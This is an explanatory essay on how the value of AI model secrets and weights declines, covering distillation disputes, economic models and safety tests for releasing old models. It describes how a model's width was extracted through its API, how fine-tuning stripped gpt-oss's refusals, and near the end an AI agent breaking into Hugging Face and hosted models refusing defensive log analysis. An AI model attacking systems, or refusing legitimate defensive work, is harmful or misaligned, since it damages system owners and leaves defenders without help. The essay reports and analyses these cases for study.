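A company can't sue a competitor for rediscovering its secret independently. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but about four months later DeepSeek published a paper on how it trained R1 to reason. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Both statements can be true, since a company can discover a method independently and still train on the outputs of another company's models.

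### Working out a network's width from its outputs

Even an ordinary hosted service can reveal something about the model's design. The best evidence is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered exact facts about five of OpenAI's models with only the access any paying customer had at the time.

A network's width is the length of the list of numbers it passes from one layer to the next. The last layer converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A typical list has a few thousand numbers, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so the scores cannot all vary independently. If three dimmers control a hundred lamps, someone who watches the lamps for long enough can tell that there are only three dimmers. Similarly, someone who collects enough scores can work out the width from the pattern in them. Width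 usually rises with the number of parameters, so it is a clue to a model's size.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

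OpenAI confirmed all five widths were correct. The researchers had asked its permission first and deleted the data afterwards. They chose not to extract the last layer of the three models with estimates, to keep the weights secure. They also left out the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request, but published the other three, reasoning that those models "have now been deprecated and so disclosing the size is not harmful". This is a rare case in which a developer and outside researchers used the age of models to agree on which secrets about them still mattered.

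The study gives little reason to think customers could steal a whole model this way. Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer, which is a small part of the network. They saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their programming interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Most of the available defences deprive legitimate customers of something, such as precise information about the model's probabilities. Another team independently found the same weakness at about the same time.

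### The 2026 dispute over distillation

Distillation yields much more than one layer's worth of information, and in 2026 it became the subject of a dispute between governments. Nobody involved objects to the technique itself. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" that labs apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that OpenAI made a similar concession in a February memo, but said it does not allow customers to use its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models".

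That month Anthropic complained that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access in China. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

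In an April 23 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described foreign distillation of American models as "deliberate, industrial-scale", according to a commentary from Fudan University. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba as well and asked for government help. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that existing export controls did not cover this kind of distillation.

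The argument intensified after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on July 16. On July 22 Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had developed it by distilling Anthropic's Fable, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before, and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration still supported open-weight models in general.

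Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27 that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

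Researchers outside China were sceptical too. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several pointed to the lack of evidence. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that others doubted the timing because Fable had come out so recently. Anthropic launched it on June 9, five weeks before K3.

Five weeks is too short to train a large model from scratch, but it may be long enough to add Fable's answers to the last stages of training, given how quickly MiniMax had switched to a new model. Moonshot's answer does not settle the question either, since K3 could have had both a better architecture and distilled training data. Most likely, K3's basic ability was Moonshot's own work, and Claude's outputs, perhaps from several versions, improved some of its skills. Kratsios has not published the evidence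 that would show how much they improved.

On July 24, two days after his accusation, a group of companies defended distillation in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter is mainly about open weights, but the signatories also ask policymakers not to confuse distillation with theft. They present it as part of a long tradition of learning from and building on existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them instead of broad limits on distillation. More than 270 organisations had signed by August 3, including Google and OpenAI.

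Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never sought a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei and the signatories do, however, both accept distillation as a technique and condemn some uses of it. The letter gives no test for which uses are unlawful.

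There is no clear legal test yet for distillation. It is not in itself illegal, according to the Reuters investigation, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Learning from purchased answers looks much like reverse engineering, which trade-secret law allows, but obtaining them through fraudulent accounts looks more like misrepresentation, which the law does not allow. The owner must also show that the rival obtained a secret, and an answer sold to any customer is hardly a secret. Hidden reasoning text is a stronger candidate because the provider deliberately conceals it.

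The reported scale grew over the summer. On September 8 the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. Two days later Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba. According to Exame, the accounts all used the same fixed prompt, designed to draw out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had sent some of its customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's replies to those customers as Kimi's, and kept the reasoning as training data. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot in the same three months.

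Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The best evidence comes from American companies' efforts to make distillation harder. In November, people familiar with the companies told Reuters that better safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model and had also slowed Moonshot. One of them said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, because their latest releases were now good enough to copy.

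## How the commercial value of a secret falls

MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's latest release suggests that competitors mostly want the newest model. A developer should therefore lose less by publishing an older one, but some kinds of loss shrink faster than others, and some may not shrink at all.

### Three possible losses

Suppose a developer is considering whether to publish the weights of a model that is *t* years old. It could lose sales, S(t), which include sales of a newer model to customers who would use the free one instead. It could lose know-how, K(t), the advantage it gets from methods and design choices that its current models share with the old one and that the release would reveal. The release could also bring lawsuits or embarrassment, with an expected cost of L(t). In return the developer gets some benefit, B, such as goodwill or useful research by outsiders. Release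 is commercially tolerable when

S(t) + K(t) + L(t) < B

This is an illustration, and all the figures that follow are invented. Yearly sales start at $400 million and halve every six months. Know-how starts at $200 million and halves every two years. In millions of dollars,

S(t) = 400 × (1/2)^(2t) and K(t) = 200 × (1/2)^(t/2)

Legal exposure stays at $10 million, and the benefit of release is $50 million.

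| Age in years | Yearly sales | Know-how | Legal exposure | Total loss | Below the $50 million benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 10 | 610 | No |
| 1 | 100 | 141 | 10 | 251 | No |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 10 | 135 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 71 | 10 | 87 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 50 | 10 | 62 | No |
| 5 | 0.4 | 35 | 10 | 46 | Yes |

After two years, sales have halved four times, to $25 million, and know-how only once, to $100 million. If the developer considered only sales and lawsuits, it could release the model after about 20 months. Including know-how delays the release to about four years and eight months, by which time the developer has probably retired the model.

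The table compares yearly sales with a total for know-how, but this makes little difference. At this rate of decline, all sales after the second year would add up to only about $18 million, and the profit on them would be smaller.

The result depends much more on what the developer publishes. K is smaller if the developer releases only the weights than if it also releases the training recipe. Legal exposure can also determine the result by itself. If L stayed at $60 million, the developer would never find release worthwhile.

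### How fast sales fall

Retirement dates give a rough idea of how long a model is worth selling. Anthropic took Claude Opus 4 offline about 13 months after its version date. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and programmers will lose access to it in January 2027, about 32 months later. But a company that needs chips for a newer model may retire one that still sells well. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* points out that when Anthropic retired two models in June 2026, every application built on them had to migrate or break. Some sales presumably moved to Anthropic's newer models.

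Prices are better evidence. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a Mozilla estimate that the cost of running a model roughly as good as GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in the three years to 2026. That 50-fold fall means the price halved about every six months, the same rate as sales in the example. Total spending may have fallen more slowly, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Still, a developer that kept charging $20 would have had very few customers.

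Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open-weight models, especially Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models in 2024. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

How soon a closed model meets this kind of competition depends on how far behind open-weight models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American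 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag was similar for earlier models on the day their weights came out, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private.

Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for general ability between January and May 2026. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap it measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

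*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind when the questions are public, but eight to ten months behind when they are private. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. The gap could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models if American limits on chips and distillation slow them down.

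Even a gap of ten months is short compared with the life of a commercial model. While no open-weight model can match a flagship, the flagship's owner can charge far more than the model costs to run, because customers who need that level of ability have few alternatives. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, competition between hosting firms pushes the price of that work towards the cost of the computing. The flagship's owner must then cut its price or lose those customers. If the gap is six months, the owner can charge the higher price for only about six months, however much the model cost to train. If it publishes the weights a year later, it adds one more free model to a market that already has several equally good ones.

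Some businesses behave this way. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Krikorian says that the most advanced models are excessive for everyday work, and that cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. The Japanese news site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which argues that customers care more about whether a model is good enough than whether it is the best. RedMonk set the standard for "good enough" at the models Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2025, and judged that open-weight models had met it by April 2026, or July at the latest.

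Yet most of the money still goes to closed models. Tom's Hardware reports that between May and September 2025, providers of closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes programmers' requests to hundreds of models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in July 2026 that business customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices.

These figures are consistent with old models losing value quickly if customers pay the premium mainly for the newest ones. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while costs drop sharply for any task that an open-weight model can handle. But the OpenRouter figure does not separate new closed models from old ones, and developers rarely publish sales for individual models. The halving of sales every six months therefore remains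 an assumption, though the fall in prices makes it plausible.

### Investors' reactions to open releases

If free models reduce what developers can earn, investors might react differently to open and closed releases. Björkegren looked for this difference in the bond market, using 23 open-weight and 24 closed model releases from late 2022 to 2025. He extended an earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which covered mostly closed models and found that long-term interest rates fell around their release.

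His main test covers the 15 business days before and after each release. Some of these periods overlap, so he could not simply compare rates before and after. He used a regression that allows for the general trend and estimates a separate effect for each day of the period, with one set of effects for open releases and another for closed ones. Adding up the daily effects gives the total change around a typical release of each kind.

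| Yield on 30-year US government bonds, 15 days after a release | Change in percentage points | Probability of so large a change by chance (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | down 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.01 or less |
| Open-weight model | up 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Difference between the two | 0.27 to 0.30 | below 0.01 |

When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the effects roughly cancelled out. The difference between open and closed releases held up in most of his checks, including one that compared the real release dates with thousands of randomly chosen sets of dates. But in some checks he could not distinguish the rise after open releases from the general trend. He found no consistent difference between strong and weak models, or between Chinese open-weight models and others.

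Bond yields depend on what investors expect for the whole economy, including growth and inflation, so they do not measure what a secret is worth to its owner. Investors may have thought that open models would spread the gains more widely, or that many more firms would borrow money to build on them. The release dates may also have coincided with unrelated news. Share prices would be a more direct test, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but the estimates were imprecise and the pattern weakened when 2025 was included. All 47 releases were of new models, so the study has no direct evidence on what happens when a company publishes an old one.

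### When openness pays

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical market in which a developer sells access to a model, a customer builds an application on it, and a rival's model arrives in a second period. At the start, the developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be. The paper counts documentation, tools and design information as part of openness, as well as weights.

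Being open makes the customer's work cheaper, so the customer builds a better application and buys more from the developer. But some of the published information also makes it easier to switch to the rival later. Experience has the opposite effect. While building the application, the customer learns the particular strengths and faults of the developer's model, and would have to start again with another. In the second period, the customer stays if

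k × Q ≥ η

where η is the developer's openness in the first period, Q is how much the customer used the model, and k is how much each unit of use helps with that model alone. The developer wants a high Q, but the openness that encourages use also raises η.

The paper illustrates the theory with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and full openness of 1.5. With these values, its formulas give the following results for three strengths of learning.

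| Strength of learning (k) | Most profitable fee | Most profitable openness | Customer in the second period | Developer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Switches to the rival | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays | 9.0 |

When learning is weak, the developer cannot profitably keep the customer, so it publishes everything, charges the high fee while it can, and accepts the loss later. Xu and colleagues call this strategy "Harvest". When learning is somewhat stronger, the developer does best by withholding information so that the customer stays ("Defend"). When learning is stronger still, it does best by cutting its fee and opening up again, because the customer then gains so much experience that leaving becomes unattractive ("Dominate").

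Both companies choose full openness in the second and final period, because there is no later competitor to help. The developer of a retired model is in that position only if nothing in the model would help a competitor against the model's successor. This means K in the earlier calculation must be close to zero.

The theory leaves out two things that matter for old models. It assumes that the competing models are about equally capable, but an old model competes with better ones. It also assumes that the developer collects its fee no matter how open the model is. Alibaba, one of the paper's examples, earns money by hosting Qwen models whose weights it has published, but anyone able to run those weights can avoid paying Alibaba.

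Xu and colleagues also find that requiring a developer to be fully open from the start can backfire. A developer that had planned to charge a low fee and build a customer's loyalty can no longer keep that customer, so it may charge the high fee instead. The customer may then do less with the model than before, despite knowing more about it. In the same theory, a requirement that took effect only in the last period would change nothing, because both companies would already have chosen full openness.

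### Value that outlasts sales

Know-how keeps its value longest when a new model reuses part of an old one. The long first stage of training produces a "base model", and a developer can build several products from the same base by changing only the later stages. Z.AI did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which the company said "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.AI had already published GLM-5.2, so it had no secret to protect. But if a closed developer did the same, publishing the retired model's weights could give competitors much of the model the developer was still selling, because they would need to repeat only the later stages.

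Outsiders usually cannot tell how much two closed models share, but OpenAI gave a clue in November 2026 by publishing a measure of how well its base models predict text they have not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. The two models need not share a base, since different designs can reach similar scores. Still, a competitor in 2025 might have found OpenAI's 2023 methods for the first stage of training useful, even though GPT-4 had long been outdated.

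The measure then improved sharply, starting with GPT-5.3. If new methods caused this, the old ones may have lost much of their value within months. The value of know-how probably falls in steps, when somebody finds a better method or competitors discover the old one for themselves. The smooth halving in the example is a simplification. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that even publishing these scores would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety standards were worth it.

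Data licences can also remain in force after a model stops selling. A publisher that licenses its archive for training may forbid the developer to pass on the text. Language models memorise some passages, and people with the weights can try to extract them without the filters that a hosted service uses. The publisher could therefore argue that releasing the weights breaks the agreement, however old the model is. These contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to know how often they would prevent a release.

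Copyright claims raise a similar problem. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, according to Axios. In the United States, a copyright owner generally has three years to sue, so the risk from the original copying should fall with time. But each new infringement starts a new three-year period, and if a court decided that a model's weights contained copies of protected works, publishing them could count as a new infringement. L(t) might therefore fall for years and then rise on the day of release, so a developer with legally doubtful training data might be safer keeping an old model in storage.

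Some customers want to keep using an old model because they have tested their software with it and tailored their prompts to it. When the developer retires the model, it hopes these customers will move to its successor. Publishing the weights would let them keep using the old model without paying the developer, so S(t) can be positive even for a model that no longer earns anything. The loss is probably small for most models, because customers who aren't tied to the old model could already have switched to an open-weight one.

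A developer can reduce this loss with a licence that restricts commercial use. Alibaba uses one for the largest version of Qwen3.8-Max, according to @IT. Such a licence does little to protect know-how, because a competitor can study the architecture of a downloaded model and use the same ideas in its own.

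## When an older model stops being a safety concern

A licence can stop honest companies from using an old model to compete with its developer, but people who want to use the model for a crime will ignore it. The safety reason for secrecy therefore ends only if releasing the model is no longer dangerous. This reason applies mainly to the weights, and most of the worry is that people will use them for hacking or for making biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction.

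### What release changes

Suppose someone finds a way to word requests that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the model is hosted, its provider can close that person's account and add a filter that applies to every customer at once. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot see the requests, because the model runs on other people's computers. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep using the original.

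The model's own safeguards are also easy to remove with further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. OpenAI trained the model with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its ability on tests such as graduate-level science questions.

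Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can collect every copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) points out that websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers. But a determined person can still get the weights from someone who kept them.

Publishing a model's weights increases the risk of misuse more if the model is retired than if it is still on sale. Nobody outside the company can use a retired model, so there is no risk of misuse unless someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

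An old model may also lack one of the better protections, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. A developer that first considers release three years after training can use only the weaker defences. Filtering does not always work, though. OpenAI roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut.

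### Two tests for an old model

A developer can judge an old model by its marginal risk, which is the harm its release would enable beyond what people could already do with available substitutes. This risk falls as substitutes spread, so DeepSeek's release of R1 weakened the safety reason for secrecy.

The developer can instead set an absolute threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which it will not publish any model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests an international agreement not to release the weights of models that match expert virologists. Age alone never brings a model below such a threshold, because a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus in 2026 could still do so in 2036. If a model was below the threshold from the start, its developer does not need to wait before releasing it.

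The two tests give different results for a model that is above the threshold but has equally dangerous substitutes already public. An absolute rule forbids its release even though the release would change little. Supporters of the rule can reply that publishing the substitutes was a mistake, and that releasing another dangerous model would make it harder to limit the damage by, for instance, removing the substitutes from download sites.

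The usual objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raises the existing danger by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and concludes that companies or regulators must first set a limit on tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one a slippery slope.

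This objection is much weaker for old models. The total risk rises only if each release is a little more dangerous than the last, and a model that is worse than existing open-weight models in every dangerous respect adds nothing. But this is hard to establish because a model's abilities are uneven, and one that has fallen behind overall may still be ahead in virology. The estimated gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models comes mostly from general tests, so it can't show whether an old model is behind in every dangerous area.

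The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends only light measures, such as simplified testing, for releasing models that are much less capable than the best closed models. This saves effort, but every model eventually qualifies because the best closed models keep improving. An old model could qualify without anyone showing that it is harmless, or even that an open-weight substitute exists.

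### OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both tests before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The model was new, but a developer could use the same tests on an older one.

Wallace and colleagues tried to find the worst an attacker could do with the weights. They imagined a skilled team with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, which could train the model further but could not have trained one like it from scratch. To simulate this attack, they removed the model's refusals, then trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it extra practice in biology, including finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

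The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the team used question sets on planning, laboratory troubleshooting and practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. On the four sets the team ran itself, the altered gpt-oss beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, by one point on one set and scored lower on the other three. On four more sets, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was also below High.

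To estimate marginal risk, OpenAI compared the altered version of gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The altered version was generally the strongest, but on most tests at least one existing model came close. At first OpenAI compared it mainly with DeepSeek's R1, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking were released during testing, and they were good enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss but did not change how close it was to the threshold.

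The team did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look too safe. The team used fairly simple software around the model, and a real attacker might get more out of it with better tools or by training it on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent.

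In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) emphasises the less reassuring results. On the test of practical knowledge, the best models scored within five percentage points of human experts, and the release could have added new biological risk. Wallace and colleagues accept that it may have added a little. They also warn developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level.

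OpenAI rated o3 below High in biology but treated ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, as High. Under the threshold test, o3 could be a candidate for release once it passed the same worst-case testing as gpt-oss, while ChatGPT Agent never would be. Under the marginal test, ChatGPT Agent might already qualify. It is 17 months old, and open-weight models now trail closed ones by less than a year, so some probably match its general ability. They would need to be tested to see if they also match it in biology.

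### Who gains from a late release

The same release can help one person a lot and another not at all, because some people find substitutes faster. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of this difference using three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distill a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Defenders include the many people who maintain and protect software, often with little money. Opportunistic misusers do harm only if it is easy.

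While a developer withholds a model, the first two groups look for substitutes. If a group finds them at a constant rate of λ per year, the share of the group still without one after t years is

exp(−λt)

A release at that point gives this share of actors a capability they lacked. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunistic misusers have a rate close to zero.

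| Years withheld | Sophisticated adversaries newly equipped | Defenders newly equipped | Opportunistic misusers newly equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 50% | about 100% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | about 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | about 100% |

If a model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, releasing it after two years helps defenders more, because 25% of defenders still lack a substitute by then, compared with 15% of adversaries. This result depends on adversaries finding substitutes faster, and Commey chose the substitution rates for illustration. Release helps adversaries more if defenders find substitutes faster, and it can also do so if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

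Opportunistic misusers can reverse the conclusion even when the rates favour release. As an invented example, suppose that equipping every defender would prevent 10 units of harm, equipping every sophisticated adversary would cause 10, and equipping every opportunist would cause 2. A release after two years prevents 2.5 units and causes 1.5 through sophisticated adversaries, so it looks worthwhile. But opportunists add 2 more, which brings the harm caused to 3.5. A release after five years prevents 0.3 units and causes 2.1. Waiting makes the balance worse because almost everyone who still lacks a substitute by then is an opportunist.

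This holds only if opportunists have no substitute for the model, and they often have one by the time it is old. When another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, opportunists can download it on the same day as everyone else. Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently and at constant rates, which rules out an event that equips all of them at once. After such an event, releasing the old model does little harm but also does little for defenders, so the case for releasing it has to rest on other benefits, such as research.

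Commey also compares four policies, using a score that combines the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for releasing weights that nobody can take back. Commey computes the score for 2,048 combinations of assumptions to find the share in which each policy scores best.

| Policy | Score with baseline values (higher is better) | Share of cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
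| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Permanent controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards improve the score even though experts can remove them, because they deter casual misusers. The amount of opportunistic misuse also strongly affects whether control is worth keeping. Permanent control is best in only 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, compared with 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

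The shares depend on the ranges of values that Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control is best in 32.3% of cases, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. The best delay for the defenders-first policy was 1.72 years, but the calculation capped the delay at two years, and Commey warns against reading the result as a recommendation. Nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find a substitute. The comparison also starts with a new model, so it does not directly rank the options for a retired one.

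### Time to prepare

Waiting can also help by giving people time to learn about a model's dangers and defend against them. Altman made this argument in Munich in 2023, The Decoder reported. He asked who in the audience wanted OpenAI to open-source a future GPT-6 immediately after training it. Many people raised their hands, and he told them it would not happen. He expected very good open models to follow after a few years, once developers understood the technology's limits and could make it safe. He was talking about open models in general and did not promise that OpenAI would release its own older ones. The delay he predicted has since shrunk to months.

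According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), people must use the delay to identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and check that it works, then repeat the process as models change. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software makers can fix the flaws a model can find. If they do, the same model becomes less dangerous without becoming less capable. However, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well most such measures work against harm involving AI. A model's age is therefore little evidence that it is safe unless people have used the delay to put defenses in place.

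Commey gives a formula for the chance that a delay succeeds. Selected defenders get the model first, and must put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the delay in years. At the baseline, μ is 2.5, so protection takes about five months on average, and a one-year delay succeeds about 70% of the time. If protection took five years on average, μ would be 0.2, and no delay could raise the chance above 17%.

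Time probably helps more against hacking than against biological weapons. Software makers can often fix a flaw quickly, and an old model's ability to find that flaw is then useless against updated systems. Developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and instructions for making a virus still work after the model that supplied them is out of date.

### Old models with new tools

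A model's weights stay the same after training, but people keep finding ways to get better results from them. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, or having it produce several answers and choosing the best. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates come from published results, not new experiments, and the techniques have improved since 2023.

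A developer that found a model harmless in 2024 cannot rely on that result in 2026. It should repeat the tests with current tools, because a model that was below an absolute threshold at launch may now be above it.

New tools for improving models matter less to the marginal risk of releasing an old model, because an attacker can apply the same tools to a newer open-weight model and usually get a more capable result. The exception is an old model that was already unusually good at something dangerous.

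### Weaknesses shared with newer models

Publishing an old model may also make its successors easier to attack. Someone with the weights can try millions of inputs in private and see how the activations change, which makes it easier to find inputs that get past the safeguards. The provider of a hosted model might notice such an attempt and stop it. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

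An old model is most likely to share weaknesses with its successor if both use the same base model, training data or safety training. Releasing the old model remains a risk until the developer stops using the shared parts, which may be long after the old model is retired. It is unclear how many weaknesses survive several generations of changes. Before a release, the developer can look for attacks that work on the old model and try them on its current ones. A release could also have some safety benefit, because outside researchers could use the old weights to find shared flaws and report them.

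### The July 2026 dispute

The July 2026 open letter defending distillation was mainly an argument that openness makes AI safer. In the text published by Microsoft, the signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that a broad community can examine open models, find their flaws and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

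An incident that month supports the last point. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later identified the main cause as one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial hosted models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Commey notes that nobody made a controlled comparison, so the case does not show how often hosted models refuse such work. According to The Indian Express, security researchers had already complained that Anthropic's safeguards blocked defensive work.

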